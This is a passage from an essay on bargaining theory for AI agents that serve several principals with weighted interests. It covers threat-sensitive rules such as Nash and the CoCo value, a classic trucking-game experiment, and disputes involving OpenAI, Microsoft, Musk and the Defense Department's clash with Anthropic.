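Each principal gets more weight by threatening, whatever the other does. Both therefore threaten and end up in the bottom right corner, where A has a weight of 0.52 because its threat is stronger. If they sign, neither jams anything, and the threats have shifted only two percentage points of weight. But the disagreement point is now (1, 0) instead of (4, 4), so a breakdown would be far worse for both than if neither had made a threat.

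Nash proved that the threat game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. The second stage follows from a model of the negotiation as well as from the axioms. In this model, each side names a demand. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for, and if not, they carry out their threats. Many pairs of demands are equilibria, but only the Nash solution survives when the sides are slightly unsure which demands are compatible.

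The model's weak point is its assumption that A commits to jamming B's machines if bargaining breaks down. Once it has broken down, A gets 3 if it jams them and 4 if it doesn't, and the model doesn't explain why A would carry out the threat. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcement is much less of a problem when the two sides meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

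### Other rules and the disagreement point

Critics of the Nash rule have mostly objected to its fourth condition. If the best outcome A could hope for improves while everything else stays much the same, the Nash rule can give A no more than before, or even less. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that takes this change into account. It selects the point on the frontier at which both sides get the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which is what each would gain if the other got only its disagreement payoff.

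With a disagreement point of (3, 1), A could gain at most 6.95 and B at most 8.54. The rule gives each about 65% of its maximum gain. A third rule, called egalitarian, gives both sides the same gain in utility.

| Rule, with disagreement point (3, 1) | Utility of A | Utility of B | Weight on A | Units to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7.63 | 6.46 | 0.54 | 58 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.54 | 6.57 | 0.53 | 57 |
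| Egalitarian | 8.00 | 6.00 | 0.57 | 64 |

A benefits from its threat under all three rules, and benefits most under the equal-gains rule, which sounds the fairest. That rule equalizes gains measured from a starting point that the threat has set.

The rules also agree when the numbers are different. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, raised one party's disagreement payoff while holding the feasible outcomes and everyone else's disagreement payoffs fixed. Under the best-known rules, that party's final payoff goes up. Bossert names the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules among those with this property.

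A threat normally lowers disagreement payoffs, often for both sides, so applying Thomson's result to A's jammer takes one more step. If a breakdown left both principals with 1, their positions would be identical and their weights equal. Raising A's payoff from 1 to 3 can then only help A. This argument depends on the quarter circle being symmetric between A and B. On an asymmetric frontier, a threat that lowers both disagreement payoffs could leave the threatener worse off, depending on the rule and the amounts. Thomson's result also assumes that the set of feasible outcomes is fixed. If A starts destroying shared equipment during the talks to show that it is serious, there is less to divide and the result no longer applies.

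With three or more principals, someone else may also gain from A's stronger position. Thomson tested the stricter requirement that only the party whose disagreement payoff rises should gain, and the standard rules do not generally meet it. *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution* (2007) identifies the bargaining problems where the Nash rule does. One is dividing compute among three principals with square-root utilities, where B and C both lose when A's disagreement payoff rises. According to *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011), a rule under which every party always loses when another's disagreement payoff rises must, given some further axioms, be a weighted version of the egalitarian rule. So principals who want to ensure that no bystander gains from another's threat may end up with a rule of the kind that gave A 64 units.

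### The CoCo value

When the principals can pay each other in money, and a dollar is worth the same to both, the rules no longer disagree. The frontier is a straight line, since a dollar less for one is a dollar more for the other, and each rule splits the gain from the deal in half. If T is the largest total they can earn together, A gets

½T + ½(d_A − d_B)

In the threat game, A therefore tries to maximize d_A − d_B and B tries to minimize it. The game is zero-sum, and such games have a definite value, which is the amount each side can guarantee against the other's best play.

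In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. A's share is half of the largest joint total plus half of the value to A of the zero-sum game played for A's payoff minus B's. They extend it to players who hold private information, provided everyone can check the relevant facts afterwards.

The main example contains no threats in the ordinary sense. Two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where they want 100. If both sellers choose the same place, they split its customers. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. Their highest combined earnings are $240, with the first at the airport and the second at the beach. If each seller instead tried to maximize their own earnings minus the other's, both would go to the beach, and the second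 would earn $50 more than the first. The bargaining rule splits the $240 equally, then moves half of that $50 from the first seller to the second, which leaves them with $95 and $145. To reach this division, the second seller pays the first $55 out of the beach earnings.

Now add a weapon. A and B earn 50 each if they work together and 20 each if they work apart. The difference is zero either way, so they split the total of 100 evenly. Then A acquires a button that destroys 20 of B's payoff and costs nothing to press. A can now be 20 ahead whatever B does, and half of that goes to A. The split becomes 60/40, and A never presses the button. (Money makes the frontier straight, so the threat turns up as a side payment of 10 and not as extra weight.)

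If pressing the button also lowered A's own payoff, the payment would be half of the damage minus half of A's loss. Once A's loss is as large as the damage, A gains nothing from having the button. Kalai and Kalai count this as an advantage over an older method, used by Robert Aumann in 1961, that compares only what each player could secure alone. Suppose both players get 2, and the first can cut the second's payoff to 0. Under the CoCo value, the first player gets 3 if doing so wouldn't hurt it, but only 2 if doing so would be ruinous for it. Under the older method, it gets 3 in both cases.

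Kalai and Kalai call a cheap threat credible even though the player may have no reason to carry it out, which is a weaker sense of the word than Schelling's. If Bob refused, Alice would have no reason to spend $500 to destroy his $10,000, yet under the CoCo value he pays her $4,750.

The formula also gives the same weight to being useful as to being dangerous. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a manufacturer can sell its product to an outside buyer instead of to its usual distributor. As long as the outside price is above cost and the distributor still offers more, each extra dollar on the outside price moves 50 cents from the distributor to the manufacturer. Each dollar of damage that A could do to B at no cost to itself also moves 50 cents from B to A.

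### Should an extra option ever hurt its owner?

Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets six axioms. The axiom that matters most for extortion is monotonicity in actions, which means that removing one of a player's options can never raise that player's payoff.

The button example shows how this forces the 60/40 split. If A could only work alone and press, A would always be 20 ahead of B. Adding an option for B that pays A 60 and B 40 keeps the full 100 available and still leaves A 20 ahead. Another axiom, payoff dominance, requires that a player who always comes out ahead should not end up behind. Together with the freedom to shift payoffs by a constant, it implies that A must get at least 20 more than B, and since they share 100, A gets at least 60. Taking the extra option away from B cannot help B, and giving A back its other options cannot hurt A, so A still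 gets at least 60 in the real game. The same reasoning from B's side shows that B gets at least 40.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, rejects the axiom using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. If the car has a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that this driver swerve some of the time, so the extra option hurts the driver who has it.

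Appel traces the error to the argument about the button. If an accident of nature had locked A into pressing it, B might sensibly pay a lot to work around the problem, but that gives B no reason to pay an A who could leave the button alone. In the threat game, A plans to press it only because A expects B to give in, and if talks sometimes broke down, A would regret the plan. Appel also objects to the incentive that the CoCo value creates. Someone who acquires a way to do $1,000 of harm, and is indifferent to using it, can expect $500 for not using it, which makes it worth spending money on new ways to hurt people. Appel later developed rules that respond less to threats, including the ROSE value.

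Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with two neighbours who share a lawn. Whoever waters it gets a benefit of 1 and the other gets 5, and if nobody waters it both get 0. It seems fair for one to water and the other to pay 2, which leaves each with 3. If one neighbour's sprinkler broke and the rule then let that neighbour enjoy the 5 for free, both would have a reason to break their own sprinklers first. Under the CoCo value, they still get 3 each after the sprinkler breaks.

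The two examples show that a founder has to choose between a rule that obeys the axiom, which rewards principals for adding weapons, and a rule that violates it, which can reward them for disabling something useful. For instance, a principal in a joint agent might sell its spare generators so that it can plausibly claim it cannot help.

Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that the axiom has limits. If one neighbour owns the lawn and the other merely enjoys looking at it, they think it may be unfair for the owner to charge for watering it. The two stories have the same payoffs and differ only in who owns the lawn. The baseline problem recurs here because the payoffs don't include information about who was entitled to what.

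### Many principals, and a model of taxes

The contest over differences needs two sides. With more than two principals, one can divide them into two camps in every possible way, let each camp maximise its own total minus the other's, and average the results. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Neyman and Kohlberg, 2017) derives a value of this kind from axioms. The value measures what a player contributes and the losses it could inflict on others, minus what it would lose by inflicting them. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) confirms that this value matches the CoCo value when there are only two players.

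With more than two principals, even sabotage that hurts everyone equally can benefit the saboteur, at least under a rule of this kind. Suppose three principals earn 50 each if all of them work together and 20 each otherwise, and A can wreck everybody's equipment, including its own, so that all three get 0. With one partner, A would lose as much as its partner, so the threat would gain it nothing. With two, the others would lose 40 in total and A only 20, so the value gives A 56.7 and each of the others 46.7.

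*Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann 1977) applies the same idea to a whole society. Citizens start with different incomes and decide on taxes by majority vote. As the economist Martin Osborne describes the model, any majority can take everything the other citizens own. The minority's only defence is to destroy its own income first, much as workers do when they strike. Neither side carries out its threat, but both threats shape the compromise.

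If everyone values each extra dollar equally, the model produces a 50% tax with the proceeds shared equally. If people could not destroy their own income, the model would produce complete equality, so the power to destroy it protects half of it from the tax. With square-root utility, like that of A and B, the tax rises to two thirds. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the last has more to lose from total ruin, relative to the value of one more dollar, and so makes a weaker threat.

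A principal that supplies compute, data or staff to a joint agent is in a similar position to these taxpayers. The other principals may be able to outvote it, but they cannot use what it refuses to hand over. However, Aumann and Kurz's citizens destroy only what they own, whereas a principal with the passwords to a shared data centre can destroy what belongs to all the principals.

### Why a rule might have to respect power

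A principal with real power may refuse to sign a founding agreement that lacks a threat-sensitive rule. How strongly this supports including such a rule depends on the kind of power. If A could reach 8 alone, an agreement that gave it 7.07 would fail. But with only the jammer, A gets at most 4 without a deal and 7.07 under equal weights, so it has no reason to walk away for good. It can only hold out in the hope of getting 7.63.

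Abreu and Pearce (2007) give reason to think that holding out can work. They start from the kind of bargaining in the strike models and add a small chance that either side is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan no matter what. Rational players imitate the stubborn ones, and each waits for the other to give in. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, a player can secure almost its whole share from Nash's threat game by demanding that share, accepting nothing less, and carrying out Nash's threat in every period until the other side concedes. If a bargaining rule gave this player less, the player would be giving up something it could get by fighting.

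Their result also narrows the wide range of outcomes in the strike models. If it carries over to weights, a threat to cut the power should leave B's weight at 0.50 instead of raising it to as much as 0.60, because a power cut hurts both sides equally. The result depends on both sides discounting the future at the same rate and being able to sign a contract that binds them from then on. Without such contracts, a wide range of outcomes is possible again, and a joint agent whose principals can reopen the weights every year is closer to that case.

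Kalai and Kalai also ask whether an arbitrator applying their rule would get the consent of players who are free to refuse. They describe a procedure in which each player agrees to take part and submits the action it would use in the contest over differences. If one player takes part, the other does best by taking part too. But if each expects the other to refuse, refusing is also an equilibrium, so a rule that respects the players' power does not guarantee that they will agree to arbitration. They add that countries choosing between trade, aid and military action may find no arbitrator who can monitor and enforce the agreement.

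A reader who replied to Appel's post suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining fails, so that everyone would prefer the rule's outcome to a breakdown. But as the reader also noted, people who always reach agreement never find out what would have happened without one. If A claims that its jammer would leave B with 1, and B claims that it would still have 3, the Nash rule gives A a weight of 0.54 on A's figures and 0.50 on B's. They can find out who is right only by letting A use the jammer.

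## Evidence from a bargaining experiment and from disputes over AI companies

Bargaining rules reward a party for having a weapon on the assumption that the two sides will reach a deal and leave the weapon unused. In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested something close to that assumption with human participants, who often failed to reach a deal and used the weapon.

### The trucking game

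The players in each pair ran imaginary trucking firms, Acme and Bolt, that sent trucks in opposite directions. A trip earned 60 cents, minus one cent for every second it took. The short route had a one-lane stretch, so if the trucks met there, one had to back up. Either player could take a long, winding road instead, but would lose 10 cents on the trip, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. The players did best by taking turns to go first. They made 20 trips and could not talk to each other.

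Some players also had a gate that could close the one-lane road to the other player's truck. Deutsch and Krauss assigned 16 pairs to each of three conditions, in which neither player, only Acme, or both players had a gate. The participants were women who worked for a New Jersey telephone company, and they played for imaginary money. The table gives the average results over all 20 trips, rounded to the cent.

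| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +$1.22 | +$0.81 | +$2.03 |
| Acme only | −$1.19 | −$2.87 | −$4.06 |
| Both | −$4.07 | −$4.69 | −$8.75 |

When only Acme had a gate, it did better than Bolt but still did $2.41 worse than when neither had one. Giving Bolt a gate as well cost Bolt another $1.81. *The Face of Bargaining* (1961) reports the same order. Pairs had the most trouble agreeing when both players could threaten and somewhat less when only one could, and they earned the most possible only when neither could. Kalai and Kalai's axiom that an extra option should never hurt its owner describes these players poorly, though it may be a reasonable requirement for an arbitrator.

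Critics doubted that the experiment tested threats. Because the players couldn't talk, they could threaten only by closing the gate, which did the damage at once. In 1966 Shomer, Davis and Kelley changed the game so that a player could signal a penalty before imposing it. Pairs who could signal did no worse than pairs who couldn't, and some used the signal to work out whose turn it was. This suggests that the harm in the original game came from using the gates, and that a threat announced in advance may help people coordinate.

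Another criticism was that players with only imaginary money at stake may close a gate out of boredom, or to beat the other player. When Philip Gallo ran a version of the game, also published in 1966, players cooperated much more for real money than for imaginary money. Messé (1971) found a similar effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People who had signed up to earn money cooperated more than people who took part for course credit, and so did people who received clearer instructions. The size of the reward made no significant difference.

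So the table probably overstates how much principals would lose from threats when they have a lot at stake and can talk, but the danger remains. Michelini (1973), in *The Norm of Equity as a Factor*, reviewed research on deterrence and noted that threats often led to disagreement, attempts to pressure the threatener, and withdrawal from the relationship. All three occurred in the disputes over AI companies.

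### Musk's ultimatum to OpenAI's founders

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit whose founders included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They had come to believe that donations would never pay for the computers they needed. Musk, one of the largest donors, gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, according to a 2026 court order (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw).

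OpenAI's founders considered setting up a for-profit company and had to decide who would control it. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the other three founders hold one seat each. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his minimum. That 25% is the figure in these disputes that most resembles a weight. OpenAI says he also demanded a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive.

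Musk later told the jury that initial control seemed to make sense "if I'm providing almost all the money here", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. He also testified that new investors would soon have diluted his majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they would give up shares and make themselves easy to fire if working with him required it. But they would not accept a structure that could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter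 much more than any individual.

Musk replied the same afternoon that they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. He added that he was not telling them to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

This was clearly withholding, but less clearly extortion. Musk was no longer asking for more control, and he had his own reason to stop paying, because he thought he might be funding somebody else's start-up for free. His email was therefore at least partly a warning by Schelling's criterion. The earlier negotiation is closer to a demand for weight, but the published emails don't show Musk threatening to cut off the money unless he got control.

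The ultimatum produced promises, but it changed the others' plans less than it changed what they told Musk. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with it. Brockman was less sure in his private notes from November, which the court order quotes. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that they really wanted Musk out.

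In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and that his involvement would "drop to near zero" unless they fixed things. OpenAI says that he had proposed making it part of Tesla, with a budget of a billion dollars, and that its staff did not want to work there. He resigned from the board on 20 February but kept paying the rent until September 2020. In March 2019 the remaining founders announced a for-profit subsidiary, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. Musk had leverage as a funder only until OpenAI found another, which took more than a year.

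### What the courts have decided

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He asked the court to make the company pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo its restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He accused the other founders of stealing a charity. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had tried to take control, had left when he failed, and was now trying to sabotage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had founded in 2023. They also argued that his donations did not commit OpenAI to remaining a nonprofit.

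That last argument is about the baseline. If the founders had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, Musk could say that his ultimatum only held them to their word. Otherwise, he was using his money to restrict what they could do. A judgment on the merits might have settled this, but on 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, explains that jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form once they had found a claim too late. So the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise.

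Musk said he would appeal but had not done so as of August 2026, according to Mondaq. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open then, and the judge had appointed a mediator for the whole case. In the counterclaims, OpenAI accuses Musk of disrupting its business with a "sham bid" of about $97.4 billion for the company in February 2025, according to Courthouse News. Musk denies the main accusations. His companies have also brought a separate antitrust case in Texas, where a judge has scheduled a jury trial for 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). The conflict has continued despite Musk's departure in 2018.

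### The staff letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed an open letter. They threatened to quit and join a new Microsoft unit led by Altman and Brockman unless the board reinstated both men, appointed new independent directors and then resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them.

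Microsoft's assurance made the threat believable, much as the rival consortium's promise makes B's threat to leave believable. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the employees could have continued similar work there. But many of them had good reason to prefer that the board give in, because leaving would have cost them money. OpenAI was preparing a share sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, that would have let them cash in some of their shares.

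The letter's signatories also complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the directors had been willing to accept that outcome, the threat should have had little effect on them. But within five days they agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, and three of the four directors left the board.

The two sides give different accounts of the dispute. The employees wrote that the directors' conduct showed they were incapable of overseeing OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that the staff had been told the only options were his immediate return or the end of the company. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require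 his removal.

The employees were not principals, and they had every right to quit. They gained a change in who would govern the company. In the 2017 argument about leaving, Brockman and Sutskever had been right that a successful company would matter more than any one person, but the later episode showed that this reasoning did not extend to almost the entire staff leaving together. Brockman was among those ready to leave in 2023, and Sutskever signed the letter too, although he had voted to fire Altman.

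One concession led to further demands. Investors told Altman they did not want the nonprofit board to be able to put their money at risk again, according to Fortune (2025).

### OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiate

OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose in which investors can hold ordinary shares. It needed Microsoft's consent to do this on the terms it wanted. Microsoft had committed $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and the 2019 agreement had made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, according to FindLaw. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

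In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed a "nuclear option" of accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive conduct and asking federal regulators to review the contract. Days later, the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract, which ran until 2030. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources. In a joint public statement, the companies described their partnership as productive and said they were optimistic about the talks.

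If the reports are accurate, Microsoft's old contract stayed in force during the talks, so it could refuse a new deal and keep its access to OpenAI's models, while OpenAI risked losing investment it needed. The Nash rule would therefore favour Microsoft. A complaint to regulators would have made a breakdown worse for Microsoft, but probably also for OpenAI, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers.

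The companies announced their agreement on 28 October 2025, and each gave something up:

- Microsoft accepted a stake of about 27%, worth some $135 billion. It would have held 32.5% if OpenAI had not raised money from other investors in the meantime.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032, and OpenAI committed itself to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
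- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing.
- An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, which would change some of Microsoft's rights.

The nonprofit kept control of the new corporation and held a stake worth about $130 billion, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). OpenAI got its restructuring without filing a public complaint against Microsoft. No one can tell from the terms whether talk of a complaint gained OpenAI anything, because the companies traded many things at once and SoftBank's deadline was pushing OpenAI to settle anyway.

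The terms of October 2025 lasted only six months, unlike the wage in Haller and Holden's model. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over a cloud deal between OpenAI and Amazon. In April Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider, and the companies capped the total revenue share that OpenAI would pay Microsoft.

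### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about how the department could use Anthropic's model, Claude. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million to supply Claude for defence work. Anthropic did not allow customers to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

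In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. The department threatened to cancel the contract if the company refused. It also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

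These threats differ in where they would have left Anthropic compared with never having dealt with the department. Cancelling the contract would have left Anthropic roughly where it started, so it resembles the case of the funder who stops paying. The designation would also have driven away other customers, leaving Anthropic worse off than if it had never worked for the department, so it is a threat on either baseline. The third would have left Anthropic unable to withhold Claude at all.

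Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He pointed out that the department was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. Officials replied that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. On that account, Anthropic was the one seeking a say in military policy through its control over a tool the armed forces needed.

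The government carried out much of its threat. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced the designation. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department and said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. With another supplier readily available, the department had less to lose by punishing Anthropic.

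Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under one law, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite the threat, and the government then did real damage to a supplier whose product its own staff were using. Someone considering only this exchange would have expected the government to back down. It may have gone ahead for the sake of its reputation, since the department deals with many AI companies, but the punishment may also make the others more reluctant to depend on government contracts.

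### How far these cases resemble a joint agent

Musk and the other founders argued over seats and shares, the staff over who should run the company, and OpenAI and Microsoft over a contract. The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to remove two prohibitions, which would have changed what Claude could do for the department without giving either party a measurable share in Claude's decisions. None of these disputes was about numerical weights in an AI system's objective. As of late 2026, no publicly known AI system serves rival principals according to agreed numerical weights, though a company or government could be running one in private.

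Existing AI assistants serve several parties at once, usually by ranking them. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for instance, put the company's own rules first, then the instructions of a business that builds on the model, then the requests of that business's customers. A party that wants more from such a system has to press for a higher rank or for the removal of a rule, because the system gives it no weight that could be raised.

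These cases are also a skewed sample, because they became public when somebody sued, leaked or published the evidence. If principals settle quietly, as the firm and union can in the strike models, outsiders may never have heard about the threats that worked best.

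## Fixing the weights in advance, and what it costs

In the disputes over AI companies, one side wanted new terms that the other had the power to grant. The founders of a joint agent could try to remove that power by fixing the weights before the agent starts and making them impossible to change. If B then threatens to destroy half the compute unless its weight rises to 0.60, A cannot comply even if it believes the threat. B would lose 2.07 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it has no reason to make it, provided it knows that the weights can't change.

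This protection covers only the weights. B could still demand money, or 10 of the 50 units of compute that A receives. Handing over that compute would have the same effect as raising B's weight to 0.55. The founders can program the agent to block transfers of compute, but they can't easily stop A from paying cash. Fixed weights also don't deter sabotage that benefits B in itself, because the agent still moves compute to B if B spoils the system for A alone.

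### Lessons from fixed prices

Economists have studied a similar promise between buyers and sellers. In the earlier example of hold-up, A turns down an investment that costs 3 and adds 4, because it expects to lose half the gain in a later renegotiation. Now suppose the gain reaches A directly, as lower costs or better output, and a contract fixes what A pays B whether or not A invests. A then keeps the whole 4 and comes out 1 ahead.

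The economists MacLeod and Malcomson worked out when such contracts lead to efficient investment, in *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts* (1993). The answer depends on what ties the partners together:

- If changing partners is costly for reasons that have nothing to do with their investments, a plain fixed price is enough. The partners still renegotiate it now and then, possibly by small amounts.
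- If both sides make investments that are worth little elsewhere, the price needs escalator clauses, which adjust it automatically, so that neither side wants to renegotiate.
- If only one side makes such investments, the result can be a "take or pay" contract, in which the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't want the goods.

Malcomson (1997), in *Contracts, Hold-Up, and Labor Markets*, sees a problem for employment contracts when both sides make specialised investments, and recommends that one side make them all where possible. For a joint agent, that might mean A builds the data centre while B contributes chips and cash that B could use elsewhere. A would then want a take-or-pay clause that obliges B to pay its share of the running costs even in months when B boycotts the agent.

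A weight sets a principal's share of all the compute, including any added later. If A pays for 44 extra units, an agent with equal weights gives half of them to B. Fixed weights stop B from demanding more than that later, but A still loses half of what it paid for. An escalator clause could raise A's weight to 0.58 when the new machines arrive, which would give A all 44 extra units and leave B with the same 50 as before.

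### Alice, Bob and the colour of the cake

Fixed weights can also make a joint agent less attractive to principals who disagree about the future. Critch and Russell show this with an example in which a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Nobody has seen the cake yet, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

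They could tell the robot to give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and by the same calculation so does Bob. Cutting the cake in half would give each of them only 20.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot follow this policy. If Alice's weight is r, the sum is 30r when she gets the whole cake, 30(1 − r) when Bob gets it, and 20 when they each get half, whatever the cake's colour.

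| Weight on Alice | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

When Alice's weight is exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between cutting the cake and giving it all to Bob. It could choose between them based on the colour, but Alice would still get at most half a cake, so she expects no more than 20. Likewise, Bob expects no more than 20 when Alice's weight is two thirds. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them below 27.

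Critch and Russell's main theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal agent has to do instead. It judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and it changes the weights as evidence comes in:

new w_A / new w_B = (w_A × P_A) / (w_B × P_B)

Here P_A and P_B are the probabilities, under A's and B's original beliefs, of everything the agent has since observed, given its own actions. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If the principals have the same beliefs, P_A and P_B are always equal and the weights never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

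Critch compares such an agent to a device for settling bets. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, both of them would like her weight to go up if the Horsemen come and down if they don't. Starting from equal weights, the formula gives her 0.82 if the Horsemen come and 0.11 if they don't.

How much the principals lose by fixing the weights depends on how strongly they disagree. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, and they would do better to cut the cake in half. An outsider could also object that the bet wastes cake, because one person gets 30 and the other nothing whichever colour turns up, while two halves are worth 40 in total. Alice and Bob can both expect 27 only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. But they decide whether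 to share a robot based on their own beliefs, so the loss can still matter when the founders negotiate.

The theorem also assumes that each principal already knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob has seen the bakery's order book, Alice should want to see it before she bets. Critch suggests she might give up some weight in exchange for such information. Principals could also bet money outside the agent and leave its weights unchanged, but somebody would have to enforce the bets.

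### The loser of the bet

The founders can let the weights change without opening them to bargaining if they fix a rule for the changes, such as Critch and Russell's formula, and let nobody alter it.

Suppose A and B, who share the 100 units of compute, hold the same kind of opposite beliefs, each 90% sure of its own forecast. With weights fixed at 0.50, each gets a utility of 7.07. Under the formula, each expects 9.06, so both would sign. If the evidence then favours A, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, A receives 98.8 units, and B receives 1.2 units, which gives B a utility of 1.10.

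B now has far more reason to make a threat than it had under equal weights, and A has more reason to believe it. If B destroyed half of the compute, B would lose only 0.32, because it has so little left, while A would lose 2.91. If A could change the weights, it would accept as few as 49.4 units to prevent the damage, so B could use the threat to win back everything it had lost. If nobody can change the weights, the threat is pointless, but B can still leave and get 4 by working alone. A would then also get 4, down from 9.94.

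Critch and Russell acknowledge this difficulty. They write that contracts with explicit bets might make negotiations more successful, "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets have been settled, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

A rule that responds to evidence also gives the principals a reason to tamper with it. Bob could paint the cake green before the robot sees it, and a principal with access to the agent's sensors or data could do something similar without threatening anyone. Overconfidence is also dangerous, because a principal who assigned zero probability to something that then happens ends up with a weight of zero, and under the formula no later accurate predictions can restore it.

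### When someone gets a better offer

Outside options can change after the founders have signed. If A's rises from 4 to 8, A leaves because staying would give it only 7.07, and B falls to 4. A weight of 0.57 for A would have given A 8 and B 6. The rule fixing the weights was supposed to protect B, but in this case it leaves B with 2 less and makes no difference to A.

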